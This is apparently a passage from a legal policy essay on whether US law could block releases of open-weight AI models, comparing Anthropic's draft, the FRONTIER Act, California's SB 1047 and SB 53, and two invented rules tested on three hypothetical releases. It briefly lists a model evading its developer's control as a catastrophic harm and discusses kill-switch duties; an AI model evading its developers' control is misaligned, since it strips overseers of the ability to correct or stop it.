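Anthropic's draft comes closest to *Freedman* on who must go to court. Commerce would have to petition a federal judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. Judges usually weigh both harms in injunction cases, so the omission might not matter, but the developer's lawyers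 would argue that Congress left it out on purpose.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination. The order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too imminent to allow it. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing inside the department, where the Secretary has the burden of justifying the order, and can then go to the federal court in Washington. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

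These are much better terms than Bernstein had, but the developer still has to start the proceedings. In 1971, in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs*, the Supreme Court upheld a customs law on obscene imports by reading deadlines into it. The government had to go to court within 14 days of a seizure, and the case had to finish within 60 days of filing. A 45-day order that doesn't require the government to go to court looks legally weak by that standard.

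Commerce could rely on a 1990 case about adult businesses in Dallas, in which three justices said the city did not have to go to court over licences. They reasoned that the city was not judging the content of films and that an applicant whose business depended on a licence had a strong reason to sue. A large AI company would also have a strong reason to sue, though a university laboratory might not. Whether the government would be judging content depends on whether testing a model's answers counts as doing so, which no court has decided.

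A temporary order may expire before a judge rules, and the developer's case could then end undecided, as Karn's and Legion LegalTech's did. American courts can still rule on a dispute if it is likely to recur and too brief to be decided in time. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled on an expired order that had limited press coverage of a murder case. Congress could avoid the uncertainty by letting a developer continue its challenge after an order ends, and challenge the rule before applying under it.

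Congress should also put the rule in a new statute, because a rule placed in the Export Control Reform Act would fall under that act's exemption from the usual court review unless Congress wrote an exception.

### How soon the harm must come

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and *imminent* risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. These requirements resemble Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case, which required direct, immediate and irreparable damage, so an order that met the draft's standard would have a good chance of surviving in court.

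The test suits a hosted model, because officials can wait for signs of an attack and then have the company cut off access. With open weights, an order issued when an attack is imminent does nothing about copies that people downloaded a year earlier. The government would have to persuade the judge that the danger is imminent as soon as the release is, even if nobody knows who will misuse the model or when.

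The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Taken literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away. That makes the definition more useful against an irreversible release. It also gives the Secretary more discretion, and unlimited official discretion was one of the main reasons the Ninth Circuit panel struck down the encryption rules. A better test for open weights would be whether the release would make a specified harm substantially more likely within a stated period, such as two years, and whether later measures could prevent that harm.

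### What California changed for open developers

In 2024, California's legislators found that a rule written for hosted models can be impossible for an open developer to follow. As introduced, SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down a model and all its copies and derivatives, which nobody who has published weights can do. The drafters narrowed the duty to models the developer controls and limited the developer's responsibility for what others do to the weights. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have been responsible for the result as a new model.

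Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, but the following year he signed a milder one, SB 53, which has no shutdown duty. It makes developers of the largest models publish risk information and report serious incidents, and it asks them to describe how they secure *unreleased* weights. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois also base their laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

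Because these laws do not make a developer wait for permission, they mostly avoid prior restraint, but they could still be challenged for compelling speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked the part of another California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated certain kinds of content. A duty to report test results is easier to defend than a duty to give opinions on controversial subjects, but the two are not always easy to tell apart.

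Congress may be about to repeat California's first mistake. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. If that duty covered downloaded copies, it would amount to a ban on open weights. California's narrower wording would avoid a ban but leave no emergency power over those copies, so officials would have to address the danger before release.

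### Whether to cover open models at all

In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) says most of the industry supported the letter, with OpenAI and Google signing a few days late. Anthropic, which has never released open weights, did not sign. It says it opposes a ban, but Masnick accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. He thinks restrictions would damage the wider AI industry more than the competing models would.

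Nvidia and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the processors on which people run open models, and Anthropic sells access to models that compete with free ones. This is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make either company wrong.

The argument for equal treatment is that a dangerous ability is at least as dangerous in a file anyone can download as in a service a company can monitor. Exempting open weights would also give a company that expected regulatory problems with a hosted model a reason to publish the weights instead. The 2025 weights control created this incentive. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill introduced that year by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have sent the most powerful models, including open-source ones, to the Department of Energy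 for testing before release.

Equal treatment could mean holding open and closed models to the same limit on harm. Open models would then fail more often because, as Hedlin notes, users can often easily remove their safeguards. A valid test of an open model therefore has to measure what it does after retraining. Equal treatment could also mean requiring the same score from both kinds of model before anyone removes the safeguards, but that would ignore most of the difference in danger.

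The better rule sets the same limit on harm for models offered as a service and models released as files. A court could accept the unequal results because they follow from a real difference between a service and a file. The government would still have to consider less restrictive options, such as letting vetted researchers use the weights first. Tech companies could not reasonably call such a rule a ban if they remained free to publish models below the limit.

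Instead of restricting releases, Congress could reward safer ones. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose offering the leading laboratories protection from antitrust law, which the laboratories want so that they can cooperate against security threats and against rivals who copy their models. In return, those that accepted would have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

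Because a company could decline the offer, the evaluation would be easier to defend than a compulsory licence. The proposal would also give American users an alternative to Chinese models. But it would do little about the riskiest developers, since a company that didn't need the protection could publish untested weights. A schedule pressures evaluators to finish on time, so the agreement should allow a release to be postponed after a failed test without the company losing its protection.

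### Three releases under two rules

Two invented rules, which borrow from the bills, show how much the choices matter.

Under the *permit rule*, a developer needs an agency's approval before posting the weights of a very large model. The developer must show that the model would not give a novice meaningful help towards a weapon that could kill more than 50 people, compared with what the novice could do without any AI model. A refusal has no end date, though the developer can appeal.

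Under the *court-order rule*, a developer gives 30 days' notice and hands over its test results. It may then publish unless a judge issues an order forbidding the release. To get an order, the government must prove that the release would substantially increase the danger beyond what all public models, including foreign ones, already create. An order lasts six months, and renewing it requires new evidence.

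| Release | Permit rule | Court-order rule | Easier to defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to a dangerous model that is already public | Refused | Allowed | Allowing it |
| Slightly ahead of that model in one dangerous skill | Refused | Probably allowed | Allowing it, unless the law caps the total added risk |
| A new dangerous ability that a foreign laboratory may match in six months | Refused with no end date | Blocked for six months | The six-month order |

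The first model, which is American, does exactly as well as a Chinese open model on every dangerous task, and the Chinese model already gives novices meaningful help. The permit rule still blocks the American model because the rule's baseline leaves out other AI models. The agency could cite *Edler* and Richey's ruling, but it would struggle if a judge applied even intermediate scrutiny. In a 1994 cable television case, the Supreme Court said that a rule under that standard must relieve a real harm "in a direct and material way". Blocking a model that duplicates an available one hardly does so, and the agency would need evidence that the American model would reach dangerous people who would not use the Chinese one.

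The second model matches the Chinese one except on a 200-question test about rescuing failed virus experiments, where it scores 64% against the Chinese model's 60%. That is a difference of eight correct answers, which could easily be luck. Under the permit rule, the developer has to show that the model is safe, so the agency refuses because of this uncertainty. The court-order rule puts the burden of proof on the government, which would probably lose.

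The court-order rule may therefore allow a series of such models. If Congress capped the total danger that releases may add, officials could explain to a judge why they had blocked this small step after allowing four earlier ones, though they would still need a better measurement than eight questions can provide.

Hardly anyone can sue over an approval, because federal courts usually require an injury that is actual or imminent. A developer who is refused permission to release a model can easily show one, but someone who fears that an unknown person will misuse the model in three years would struggle to. An agency that cared only about its record in court would therefore approve too many releases, so Congress should require it to publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals.

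The third model can guide a novice through a step in making a pathogen, which no public model can do. Both rules initially block its release. The government's evidence is strongest in this case, provided the tests involved people doing the work and not just a model answering questions. If the court-order rule also required imminent harm, as Anthropic's draft does, the government might lose even this case, because it could rarely name an attacker.

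The forecast about the foreign laboratory should affect how long the order lasts, not whether the judge grants it. A model that may exist in six months does not meet the first of the old foreign-availability tests, which required an item to be "available in fact", and laboratories miss their release dates. Under the court-order rule, the government would have to return to court after six months and show that no equivalent had appeared. If the foreign weights came out after two months, the developer should be able to ask the judge to end the order early. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires the Secretary to rescind an order once the risk has passed.

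At first, the agency could defend its refusal under the permit rule with the same evidence. Its position would weaken once the foreign weights were public, because its baseline would still exclude them and the refusal would continue until the developer won an appeal. A six-month order is also easier to explain to a judge, because the delay gives defenders time to prepare.
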